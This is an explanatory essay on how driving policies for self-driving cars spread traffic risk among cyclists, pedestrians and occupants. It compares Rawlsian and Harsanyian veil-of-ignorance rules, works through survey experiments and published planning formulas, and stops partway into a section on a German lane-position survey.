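# Choosing traffic-risk rules for self-driving cars from behind a veil of ignorance

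## What a driving policy distributes, and what it means to choose without knowing your position

A self-driving car's software sets its speed, its position in the lane and the gap it leaves to other people, and each of these settings shifts some danger from one person to another. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the front. If it passes without leaving its lane, it stays well clear of the oncoming car but goes close to the cyclist. If it moves towards the centre line, the cyclist gets more room, but the people in both cars face a greater risk of a head-on crash. Waiting behind the cyclist until the road is clear is often better than either, though it takes longer and an inattentive driver behind might hit the car. Nearly every pass is uneventful, but a large fleet makes this pass millions of times, so the car's sideways position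 affects who gets hurt.

One proposal for settling such questions is to have people choose the rule from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing whether they will be the cyclist, the passenger or the oncoming driver. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi each developed a version of this idea to think about a just society, and psychologists have since presented versions of it to study participants.

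A *position* is a place in the situation that a person could turn out to occupy, so the overtaking scene has at least three. *Traffic risk* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given road user. A cyclist and a belted driver may face the same chance of a collision, but the cyclist runs the greater risk because she has no car body to protect her. A *driving policy* is the settings and learned behaviour that determine a self-driving car's speed, its position on the road and the gaps it leaves, and therefore how much risk each road user bears. Developers train much of this behaviour on recorded driving, so a policy can favour one group even if no engineer wrote down a preference.

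This example uses made-up numbers, with a death scored as 100 points of harm. A collision with the self-driving car causes the cyclist 50 points of harm on average, and a collision between the two cars causes 20 points to each car's sole occupant. On the close pass, the self-driving car hits the cyclist in 4 of every million passes and the oncoming car in 1. On the wide pass, it hits the cyclist in 1 of every million passes and the oncoming car in 5.

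| Harm per million passes | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4 × 50 = 200 | 1 × 50 = 50 |
| Passenger in the self-driving car | 1 × 20 = 20 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Driver of the oncoming car | 1 × 20 = 20 | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Sum | 240 | 250 |

Moving over barely changes the total danger on the road, but it cuts the cyclist's share by three quarters and multiplies the other two shares by five.

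### Who dies on the roads now

An estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025, according to *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. About 56% were in passenger vehicles, including SUVs, pickups and vans, while 18% were pedestrians, 16% motorcyclists and 3% cyclists. Deaths fell from 2024 by 10% among vehicle occupants and 8% among pedestrians, but rose by 4% among cyclists. People outside a vehicle, including motorcyclists, accounted for 20% of US road deaths in 1996 and 38% in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026).

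The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) gives a final count of 19,350 road deaths in the European Union in 2025. The Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* has the most recent official breakdown by road user, which probably describes 2024. Car occupants account for 44% of deaths, riders of motorbikes and mopeds 21%, pedestrians 18% and cyclists 9%. In urban areas, however, pedestrians, cyclists and riders of powered two-wheelers and devices such as e-scooters make up 70% of deaths, and the crashes that kill them overwhelmingly involve cars and lorries.

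Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization. In WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), Etienne Krug, a WHO director, notes that more than half of those who die are not in a car. Motorcyclists account for nearly a third of deaths.

These figures are shares of deaths, not measures of the danger of a given trip. Americans don't cycle much, so each ride could carry a high risk even though cyclists account for 3% of deaths. The figures also come from roads where humans did nearly all the driving, and a self-driving fleet might produce a different pattern. They are still the baseline from which any new driving policy would shift harm.

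### Why people who know their position judge the rule badly

If the three people in the overtaking example voted, each knowing who they are, the close pass would win two to one, because the cyclist wants the wide pass and the two people in cars want the close one. If two more cyclists were riding alongside the first, the wide pass would win three to two. The result depends on who happens to be on the road, so neither vote is evidence about which pass is fair.

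Real people are not quite that self-interested, but the best-known surveys on self-driving cars found a good deal of self-interest. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015, all about crashes in which somebody was bound to die. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

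"Everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs," Rahwan says in MIT News' *Driverless cars*. In the third survey, participants imagined riding alone, with a coworker or with a family member. They rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to buy a car that would minimise casualties and one that would put its passengers first. With a family member aboard, the median was 19 for the first car and 50 for the second. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program for the car they would buy themselves.

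Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning a situation in which each person is tempted to do something that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. When asked whether government should regulate for such sacrifices, participants gave average ratings below the midpoint of the scale, even in the most favourable case, where they imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. These results count against the charitable reading that people would gladly ride in a casualty-minimising car so long as they weren't the only ones doing it, since the law would have bound every car. The researchers concluded that such a law might lead to more deaths overall, by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer in other ways. Some of the resistance may have been distrust of government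 rather than self-protection, and we can't separate the two from these surveys.

Another reason for caution is that the participants earned 25 cents each for stating intentions about a product almost none of them had ever ridden in. More important for driving policy, every death in the scenarios was certain, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. People are unlikely to buy a car that will definitely kill them, but they might buy one that adds a few chances in a million to their own risk and takes more than that off a cyclist's.

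The buying questions also put people only in the passenger's seat. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned each participant to be a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Participants saw overhead sketches of a car that could not stop in time, an obstacle, and one, two, five or ten pedestrians on the road. They had 15 seconds to choose whether the car should sacrifice its passenger or the pedestrians. The researchers ran the experiment first with 325 people, largely students, and then with 365 people from an online panel. Both times, people in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger and people in the passenger role the least, whatever the number of pedestrians. Observers came in between, although with five or more pedestrians they no longer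 differed reliably from those in the pedestrian role. Because the roles were random, differences in character or driving habits are not a plausible explanation.

In two further experiments, with one pedestrian and one to ten passengers, preferences in all three roles shifted towards saving the passengers as their number rose. Mayer and colleagues then tested whether people who said they would sacrifice themselves were only being polite. They put 1,380 participants in the pedestrian's place, against five passengers. Some answered directly, and the rest answered through a method that mixes in their month of birth so that nobody can work out any individual's answer. The share who wanted the car to spare them and kill the five passengers was 41.0% when asked directly and 40.1% with the disguised method, which suggests that the majority who chose to sacrifice themselves meant it.

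The effect of role is not always so strong. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) began with a dilemma between one passenger and one pedestrian. Most people in the passenger role still spared the pedestrian, with 32.4% choosing to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% in the pedestrian role and 30.7% of observers. Time pressure made a bigger difference than role. When people had to answer within about five seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% when they had longer. In two of the later studies, the gap between passengers and pedestrians was not statistically significant, though the estimates were about as large as in the first study and one of the two samples was half the size of the first study's.

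Knowing their own position influences people's judgement but does not determine it. Even a ten-point shift is a problem for anyone who wants one rule for both cyclists and drivers, because a survey's result will depend partly on how many of each took part.

Observers have nothing to lose either way, which makes them look neutral but also means they lose nothing by answering carelessly. They may not be as neutral as they look, either. When Mayer and colleagues put two or more passengers in the car, the observers from the online panel answered much as the passengers did, while the pedestrians answered differently. The observers may simply have been concerned for the greater number. Or they may have found it easier to imagine themselves in the car, since most adults who answer surveys are drivers (89% of those in the first study by Frank and colleagues had a licence). Behind a veil of ignorance,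 the chooser has something at risk in every position, so she has a reason to think about all of them.

### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the same veil

In his version, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people agreeing on the principles of their society from an equal starting point, which he called the original position. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of moral theories built on agreement, describes these people as rational and self-interested. They do not know their class, wealth, social status or personal traits such as intelligence and health, so they cannot tailor principles to their own advantage.

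Rawls argued that such people would reason by *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Applied to a whole society, this leads to his view that inequalities are unjust unless there is equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

Not knowing your position doesn't by itself justify maximin. If you know that the bad position is very rare, you might sensibly gamble. Rawls ruled out this gamble by assuming that people behind the veil have no basis for estimating how likely they are to land in any particular position. He gave two further conditions under which maximin makes sense: the chooser cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and the options she rejects could leave her in an intolerable position.

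In the overtaking example, a chooser who follows maximin picks the wide pass, because the worst-placed people there bear 100 points of risk each, whereas the cyclist bears 200 on the close pass. She can reach this answer only by comparing the *risks* attached to the positions. If she compared the worst possible outcomes, she would have no way to choose, because the worst outcome of both passes is a death. Rawls also compared positions by what a person in them could expect.

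Harsanyi had arrived at a similar device earlier, in papers of 1953 and 1955, and he came out somewhere else. His chooser doesn't know who she will be either, but she gives herself an equal chance of being each person affected. If there are *n* people and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ stand for how well each of them fares under a policy, her expected result is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

which is just the average. A rational person, on the standard theory of choice under risk, picks the policy with the best expected result, so she picks the highest average. For traffic that means the lowest average risk and, as long as the number of people stays the same, the lowest total too. The close pass averages 80 points per person and the wide pass about 83, so Harsanyi's chooser takes the close pass and the cyclist gets less room.

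For both Harsanyi and Rawls, the veil makes the choice impartial by removing the chance to favour oneself, but each had to add his own theory of how to choose under uncertainty. Harsanyi thought Rawls's theory was plainly absurd. In a 1975 critique, he pointed out that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit her. Rawls had written the year before that he did not mean the criterion for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat her patients. Passing one cyclist certainly looks small-scale. A policy copied into every car of a large fleet is less obviously so, but applying maximin to it goes beyond what Rawls claimed.

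Better traffic data couldn't confirm either Harsanyi's premise or Rawls's, because both men chose their premises for moral reasons. Harsanyi stipulated equal chances so that each person would count the same, while Rawls withheld the odds. Harsanyi's premise may seem more natural for traffic because crash records and travel surveys give at least a rough idea of how often people are on bicycles and how often they are in cars, but he didn't derive his equal chances from such records.

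When only money is at stake, a very cautious version of Harsanyi's chooser would roughly agree with Rawls, because someone who dreads poverty enough will choose almost as maximin recommends. This doesn't hold when death is the only harm at stake. If the chooser has an equal chance of being in each position, every policy gives her a single overall probability of dying, which is the average across the positions, and she will want that probability to be lower however cautious she is. To arrive at maximin, she has to distrust the odds or care about how the risk is spread among people as well as about her own survival. So if participants in an experiment know the odds, face only the risk of death and still protect the worst-placed person, fear for themselves is a poor explanation of their choice.

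### What changes when the choosers are real people

Rawls and Harsanyi used argument to work out what idealised people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they did not need to ask real people. Le Pargneux separates normative theories, about what people ought to do, from descriptive ones, about how moral thinking actually works. An experiment with participants is descriptive. It can show that 60% of a sample chose one policy over another when they did not know their position, but concluding that cars should follow that policy requires a further argument about why choices made under those conditions deserve respect.

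Participants in an experiment also know more about themselves than people behind Rawls's veil do. A participant who cycles to work every day cannot forget that she does just because the instructions ask her to. The researcher can only ask her to imagine not knowing it, or leave her position in the scenario to chance. Rawls's veil hides nearly everything about a person, including health, while a traffic experiment typically hides only the person's position. An eighty-year-old man who might turn out to be the pedestrian will very likely picture an eighty-year-old pedestrian.

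An experimenter also has to decide what to tell participants about their odds of being each person affected. Telling them the odds are equal adopts Harsanyi's premise. Telling them nothing is closer to Rawls, but participants can then guess the odds themselves, perhaps assuming that they will probably be in the car because they usually are. Participants in two studies can therefore be answering different questions, even if both studies report choices made behind the veil of ignorance.

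Real participants disagree, unlike the people in Rawls's original position, who all reach the same conclusion because they have the same information and reason in the same way. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a bare majority is enough to determine how cars treat the minority.

An experiment, unlike a thought experiment, can test whether the veil changes anyone's mind. Mayer and colleagues suggest using the veil to narrow the gap between passengers and pedestrians. They cite Huang and colleagues, who had participants consider a dilemma without knowing which of the affected people they would be. In a second dilemma, these participants leaned more towards saving the greater number than a control group did. That is a shift towards Harsanyi's answer, but asking participants to imagine being any of those affected may have led them to compare the numbers of people.

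## Writing the risk rules that people will choose between

A *risk rule* is a general principle for choosing between driving policies that spread risk differently. Someone has to write the candidate rules before people behind a veil of ignorance can choose between them. An instruction such as "be fair to cyclists" is too vague to be a candidate, because two people could agree to it and still want cars to drive differently.

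Suppose that 10 of every 100 road users in a town are pedestrians, 20 are cyclists and 70 are car occupants. For simplicity, each person always travels the same way and every serious injury is equally bad, so the injury rate can stand in for traffic risk. The town can have one of four driving policies. The numbers are invented.

| Serious injuries a year per 100,000 people | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
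| Pedestrians | 12 | 9 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Car occupants | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Population average | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.95 | 7.29 |

The average weights each group by its size, so for policy A it is 0.1 × 12 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 6.6. Policy A is the safest for people in cars and the most dangerous for cyclists, much like the close pass in the overtaking example. Compared with A, policy B halves the cyclists' risk and more than triples the occupants' risk. C and D are compromises, and D is the safest of the four for pedestrians.

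### Five rules and their formulas

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives formulas for five principles for distributing risk. Their software uses the formulas to compare possible paths for a single car, but most of them work equally well for comparing whole driving policies. Below, *R*ᵢ is the risk to person *i* under a given policy and *n* is the number of people.

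The *least-total rule* is to choose the policy with the lowest risk summed over everyone. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle and divide the sum by the number of people, so that the score doesn't grow just because the street is busier:

(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*

This is the population average in the table, and A has the lowest.

The equality rule is to choose the policy with the smallest differences in risk. Its formula averages the gap |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| between two people's risks over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of people. The average gap in the town is 6.83 injuries per 100,000 under A and only 1.17 under B, so B wins. A weakness of the rule is that a policy can win by making everybody worse off. A fifth policy that injured 11 per 100,000 in all three groups would beat B on equality, even though B is safer for pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants alike. Geisslinger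 and colleagues use equality only alongside other principles, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

The *maximin rule* is to choose the policy under which the person at greatest risk is as safe as possible. In symbols, it minimises the largest of *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. Cyclists face the greatest risk under all four policies, at 20, 10, 14 and 13, so the rule leads to B again. (The maximin formula in the planner is different, because it uses harm in place of risk.)

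A *risk cap* is a limit *R*max that no position's risk may exceed. Among the policies that meet the cap, the rule chooses the one with the lowest total risk. A cap of 15 excludes A because its cyclists' risk exceeds 15, and the rule chooses C from the other three. The choice changes with the cap. It is A at 20 or more, C from 14 up to 20, D from 13 up to 14, and B from 10 up to 13. No policy meets a cap below 10, so the rule also needs a fallback.

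The responsibility rule gives less protection to whoever causes the danger. Each person gets a number *r*ᵢ, from 0 for no responsibility up to almost 1, and the higher the number, the more the rule discounts that person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues list three grounds for responsibility: breaking traffic rules, bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, and having had more room to avoid the collision, which is usually true of a driver who runs into the car in front. They keep *r*ᵢ below 1 because at 1 the rule would give that person's safety no weight.

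There seems to be a slip in the published formula. Geisslinger and colleagues subtract the plain sum of all the *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ from a least-total score that they have already divided by *n*. With ten people on the road, anyone whose *r*ᵢ was above 0.1 would then count negatively in that part of the calculation, and the car would improve its score by endangering them. The paper says it wants to rule out exactly this, so the discount presumably belongs inside the average:

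((1 − *r*₁)*R*₁ + (1 − *r*₂)*R*₂ + … + (1 − *r*ₙ)*R*ₙ) / *n*

The injury rates in the example don't show who caused the injuries, so the rule needs a further assumption. Suppose it treats car occupants as partly responsible, because their vehicles do most of the damage, and discounts their risk. If the discount is less than 20%, the rule still selects A. Between 20% and about 49% it selects C, and above that it selects B. If the rule instead treats pedestrians who step out without looking as responsible, it selects A whatever the discount.

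| Score (lower is better) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total: average risk | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.95 | 7.29 |
| Equality: average gap between two people | 6.83 | 1.17 | 3.63 | 2.72 |
| Maximin: highest risk | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Cap of 15: average risk | excluded | 7.8 | 6.95 | 7.29 |
| Responsibility: 30% discount for occupants | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.01 | 6.14 |

D doesn't come first in any row, but it is still a reasonable policy. Someone who thought pedestrians should take priority over everyone else would choose it.

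### How the planner combines the rules

At each time step, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner generates many trajectories the car could follow over the next few moments and estimates every road user's risk on each. A neural network predicts where other people are likely to go, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate how likely the car is to hit them at each point along a trajectory. Each person's risk is the highest value of collision probability times harm along that trajectory.

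The harm estimate runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model fitted to NHTSA crash records, in which the benchmark is the probability of a serious injury. The model's main ingredient is how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions, this is

Δ*v* = *m*B / (*m*A + *m*B) × √(*v*A² + *v*B² − 2*v*A*v*B cos α)

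When a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a speed change of about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and about 2 km/h for the car. The model also has separate settings for people inside and outside vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and measures of quality of life, so the planner treats every pedestrian as equally fragile.

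Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, certain to collide, over the risk cap, and valid. It picks from the best level available. In one of the paper's illustrations, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap, so the car stays behind them. A cap needs a fallback in case every trajectory exceeds it. When that happens, the planner chooses among them by risk alone and ignores comfort and travel time.

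When there are valid trajectories, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, and follows the cheapest one. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

*J*risk = *w*B*J*B + *w*E*J*E + *w*M*J*M − *w*B*J*R

The *J* terms are the scores for least total (B), equality (E), maximin (M) and responsibility (R), and the weights *w* set how much each one matters. Geisslinger and colleagues think no single principle is enough for a fair distribution. They leave the weights and the cap to be settled by social consensus and propose user studies as the next step.

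The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in regions including the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They compared their ethical planner, with all its weights set equal, with a selfish one that minimised only the self-driving car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They left responsibility out because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did.

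Since most risks were close to zero under all three planners, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Taking risk into account made everyone safer. The self-driving car faced similar risks with the ethical and selfish planners, but people outside it, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks with the ethical one. The ethical planner moved some risk onto the car, but it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more. They still bore more risk than the car did, because a collision does them more harm.

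The results were less clear in the simulated crashes, where the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the risk estimates are only useful if they predict crashes, so the evidence that the ethical planner protects other people better than a selfish one is still fairly weak. The test also provides little evidence about the individual rules, because the ethical planner used several at once. We can't tell whether maximin protected the cyclists or whether the least-total rule would have done so by itself.

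### Worst harm or worst risk?

The least-total and equality terms in the planner use probability times harm. The maximin term uses harm alone:

*J*M = (the largest *H*ᵢ)^γ

Here *H*ᵢ is the harm that a collision would do to person *i*, and γ is a number of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues say the term applies "regardless of probability". They wanted at least one term to measure severity separately, since a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same product of probability and harm. That's a sensible aim, but the resulting rule is quite different from choosing the policy that is best for the person at greatest risk.

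Suppose one trajectory carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with harm 0.9, and another a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with harm 0.6. The planner's maximin term favours the second, although its risk is more than 600 times as high. The exponent γ is meant to compensate for ignoring how unlikely most collisions are. With γ = 2, the two harms shrink to 0.81 and 0.36, but the term still favours the second trajectory, however large γ is. Most risks are tiny, so unless γ is large, this term will usually be far bigger than the others, and equal weights won't give the principles equal influence.

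In the overtaking example, comparing worst outcomes couldn't distinguish the close pass from the wide one. Maximin over harm would also fail to distinguish the four policies in the town, because all of them cause some serious injuries.

Another Rawlsian rule, proposed in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), does use probability. It is meant for situations in which every available action leads to a collision. The rule minimises the largest *expected* harm, which is probability times harm, provided that nobody else's expected harm passes a danger threshold. It also requires the car to keep to the traffic code and not to endanger uninvolved people, for example by driving onto the pavement. This combines maximin with something like a risk cap and a responsibility rule, so support for "the Rawlsian option" could mean support for any of the three.

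### Leben's algorithm and Keeling's objections

The philosopher Derek Leben had already proposed a version based on chances of survival. His paper *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) deals with dilemmas in which any action harms either pedestrians or passengers. The algorithm takes the car's estimate of each person's probability of survival under each action, then works out which action a self-interested person would accept in Rawls's original position. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that this person would use maximin.

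*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes a car with one passenger when four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes and goes straight on, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The algorithm compares the lowest chance of survival under each action, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, and selects the action with the higher one. The car therefore brakes and hits the pedestrians. On these figures, braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03. If the pedestrians' chance were 0.01 and the passenger's 0.05, the car would swerve.

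When the lowest numbers are equal, the algorithm needs a tie-break. Leben's 2017 method removed every instance of the tied number and compared what was left. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, replaces this with *leximin*, which removes only one instance from each side before comparing again. He gives the example of one action with payoffs of 1, 2 and 2 and another with payoffs of 1, 1 and 2. The first is better for one person and worse for nobody, but the original method is indifferent because removing all the 1s leaves only 2s on both sides. Leximin leaves 2 and 2 against 1 and 2, so it chooses the first action. In the classic dilemma of one certain death against five, the original method chooses at random, whereas leximin saves the five.

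Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we should reject Leben's answer. Rawls had the people behind the veil share out primary goods, which are things anyone would want whatever their plans in life. Survival is such a good, but one of Keeling's objections is that a *probability* of survival may not be. If it isn't, the people in Leben's version are choosing between gambles and need a theory of rational gambling.

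Keeling's argument also relies on the Archimedean property, part of the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under this property, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A with a small enough chance of C to a guaranteed B. Most people accept this whenever they drive to a restaurant when they could eat at home. Someone who judges each option only by its worst possible outcome can't accept it, which was Harsanyi's point about crossing the street.

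Leben is less exposed to this because his payoffs are already probabilities. His algorithm would allow everyone to run a one-in-a-million risk. It leaves out only the chooser's chance of turning out to be each person. If the chooser in the blog's example is equally likely to be any of the five people, her chance of survival is about 24% if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves, so no ordinary self-interested person would choose to brake.

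Rawls could reply that people behind the veil don't know the odds. Leben can't make this reply as easily, because he assumes the chooser has an equal chance of being in the next-worst position when he explains why she should move on to it after a tie. He says in a note in the book that it matters whether one person or two suffer the same harm, but that Harsanyi's average goes further by letting the happiness of many outweigh the suffering of one. I don't think self-interest can support that distinction, though a moral objection to adding up small benefits across people might.

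Leximin also considers how many people are at risk only when two payoffs are exactly equal, and estimates from crash data almost never are. If the pedestrians' chance of survival were 0.050 and the passenger's 0.049, the car would still hit four people to spare one, because of a difference too small for any crash model to measure. The algorithm could avoid this by treating nearly equal chances as tied, but somebody would have to choose the size of that tolerance, as with the level of a risk cap.

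Leben does answer two other objections directly. One is that the algorithm favours whoever is most likely to die, so a motorcyclist might be better off without a helmet. Leben replies that such dilemmas are extremely rare, while a helmet helps in any ordinary crash. His reply is convincing for dilemmas but less so for everyday driving, where a car could give helmeted cyclists slightly less room each time it passes them. The helmet would probably still be worth wearing, but the cyclist would lose part of its benefit. The other objection is that hitting four people to save one is absurd. Philosophical Disquisitions reports his reply that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That's true, but some rules give such results more often than others.

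Other theorists have reached the least-total rule from much the same assumptions. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) examines an argument that self-interested people who don't know their position in a future accident would agree to minimise harm. The paper rejects the argument because it ignores whether a person was involved in the situation to begin with. This objection is close to the concern behind the responsibility rule.

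### How the menu shapes the result

An experiment can't measure support for a rule it doesn't offer. Suppose that 35 of 100 participants favour the least-total rule, 35 favour maximin and 30 want a cap of 15. If the experimenter offers only policies A and B, the supporters of the cap will choose B, because A puts cyclists over the cap. B then wins by 65 to 35, and the experimenter may report that nearly two thirds of people are Rawlsians. If the experimenter also offers C, no policy gets more than 35 votes.

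A longer list of options doesn't help distinguish two rules if both still lead to the same policy. Maximin and equality both lead to B, so a vote for B could reflect either rule. To separate them, the experimenter could add a policy with rates of 8 for pedestrians, 10.2 for cyclists and 8 for car occupants. It has smaller gaps than B but a slightly higher maximum rate, so equality leads to the new policy and maximin still leads to B. The new policy is also safer than B for pedestrians, which gives people a reason to consider it seriously.

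D is useful for the opposite reason. If many participants choose it, they are probably following a principle that the experimenter didn't think of, such as putting pedestrians first. They might instead want a cap of 13, or just like a policy that avoids extremes, so the experimenter would have to ask them why.

The wording of a rule can also mislead participants. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes Leben's maximin choice as the one that minimises how bad the worst case is. A participant who read that would probably think of the severity of the worst injury, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' formula. Leben instead compares chances of survival. Labels such as "fair" or "utilitarian" are worse, because people can respond to the label without working out what the rule does.

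The same policies can also look different depending on whether the experimenter presents the risks as rates or as counts. People who see rates may think mainly about cyclists, whose risk falls from 20 under A to 10 under B. In a town of a million people, switching from A to B means 23 fewer serious injuries a year among pedestrians and cyclists but 35 more among people in cars. People who see these counts may notice that B leads to 12 more serious injuries overall. The experimenter should show both, though this makes the task harder.

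Participants may also endorse a rule but reject the policy it leads to. Somebody who agrees that cars should protect the person at greatest risk could still choose C over B after seeing the added risk to car occupants. The experimenter should therefore ask about the rule and the policy separately, and treat a mismatch as a finding. Participants could set the number for a risk cap themselves. They could also adjust the car's position with a slider, without seeing any rules. One setting will usually fit several rules, so the experimenter would need to repeat the task with different numbers to tell the rules apart.

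## Choosing the driving situation to put to people

To find out which risk rule people prefer, a researcher has to show them a situation in which the rules lead to different choices. Most researchers have used an unavoidable crash, where each option is certain to kill somebody. The alternative is ordinary driving, such as passing a cyclist, where a collision is very unlikely whatever the car does and people decide only how to spread a small risk.

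### What a crash dilemma can measure

Suppose a car has to kill either one person or five. Under the least-total rule it kills the one, but several of the other rules don't settle the choice. Maximin produces a tie because the person at greatest risk is certain to die either way (Leben's later method needs a tie-break to save the five). Both options exceed any risk cap. The equality rule also produces a tie, because 5 of the 15 possible pairs of people consist of one victim and one survivor whichever side the car spares. A large majority's choice to save the five therefore shows that people care about numbers when nothing else separates the options, but not whether they would prefer the least-total rule in traffic, where the other rules do distinguish between the options.

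A crash dilemma also fixes the probability of a collision at 100%, so it can't show how people weigh frequent minor collisions against rare serious ones. In his doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) gives the example of replacing junctions with roundabouts. Collisions become more frequent, but at lower speeds, and fewer are severe. A driving policy involves the same kind of trade-off.

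An engineer also can't work out where a car should drive in its lane from votes in a crash dilemma. Even if 80% of people would spare the cyclist, the engineer still wouldn't know whether the car should pass her at a distance of one metre or two.

Some critics think the crash is implausible. In Krügel's review, Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable collision, and Himmelreich argues that a car with enough control to choose its victims would probably have enough control to avoid hitting anyone. Neither objection applies to choosing a lane position, since a moving car always has to be somewhere in its lane. Frank and colleagues concede that their dilemmas exaggerate the decisions a self-driving car will face, and recommend studying more likely ones, such as overtaking slow vehicles.

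Small risks add up to deaths across a large fleet, which is the best defence of crash dilemmas. But nobody can know in advance who will die. Each road user faces only a slightly higher or lower risk, and may feel differently about that than about being chosen to die.

### Replacing certain deaths with small chances

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, tested whether people's answers change when a dilemma involves small chances of death instead of certain death. In three online studies, a total of 1,011 Americans each judged one dilemma as an outsider.

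The first study used the standard trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Of the participants who saw this version, 92% wanted to divert it. Support was almost the same, at 91%, when the five had a 1% chance of escaping. The second study raised that chance to 20%, 50% and then 80%, and support fell gradually, to 49% when the chance was 80%.

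In their third study, Krügel and Uhl moved the problem to a road. An empty self-driving car approaches a narrowing lane and has to endanger either five road workers on one side or a single worker on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%, while the chance of hitting the five varied. The table shows the expected deaths on each side, assuming a collision kills everyone there, and which side the car would endanger under two of the rules.

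| Chance of hitting the five | Expected deaths per 1,000 cars: endanger the five | Endanger the one | Least-total rule | Maximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50 | 10 | the one | tie |
| 0.8% | 40 | 10 | the one | the five |
| 0.5% | 25 | 10 | the one | the five |
| 0.2% | 10 | 10 | tie | the five |

When the chances of being hit were equal, 90% of participants wanted the single worker to bear the risk. That share fell as the five became less likely to be hit, almost exactly as it did in the trolley version. So making every probability a hundred times smaller hardly changed the choices of people with no stake in the outcome.

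The results count against both minimising the number of collisions and maximin. Either rule would have the car endanger the five as soon as their chance of being hit dropped below 1%, and participants never clearly favoured this. The even split at the last step is roughly what the least-total rule predicts, since the expected deaths there are equal. But if everyone had applied that rule strictly, support for protecting the five would have stayed near 90% until the last step and then dropped suddenly. The gradual decline suggests that some participants gave extra weight to how likely a collision was, or to the greater risk borne by the single worker. We can't tell which from these dilemmas, because both concerns favour the same choice.

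### The German survey of lane position

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, gave people a task much closer to setting a driving policy. In December 2021, they ran an online survey of 1,807 people in Germany, aged 18 to 69 and representative by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw one of 29 pictures of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users, and moved the car to whichever of 99 sideways positions seemed right. The car's starting position was random.

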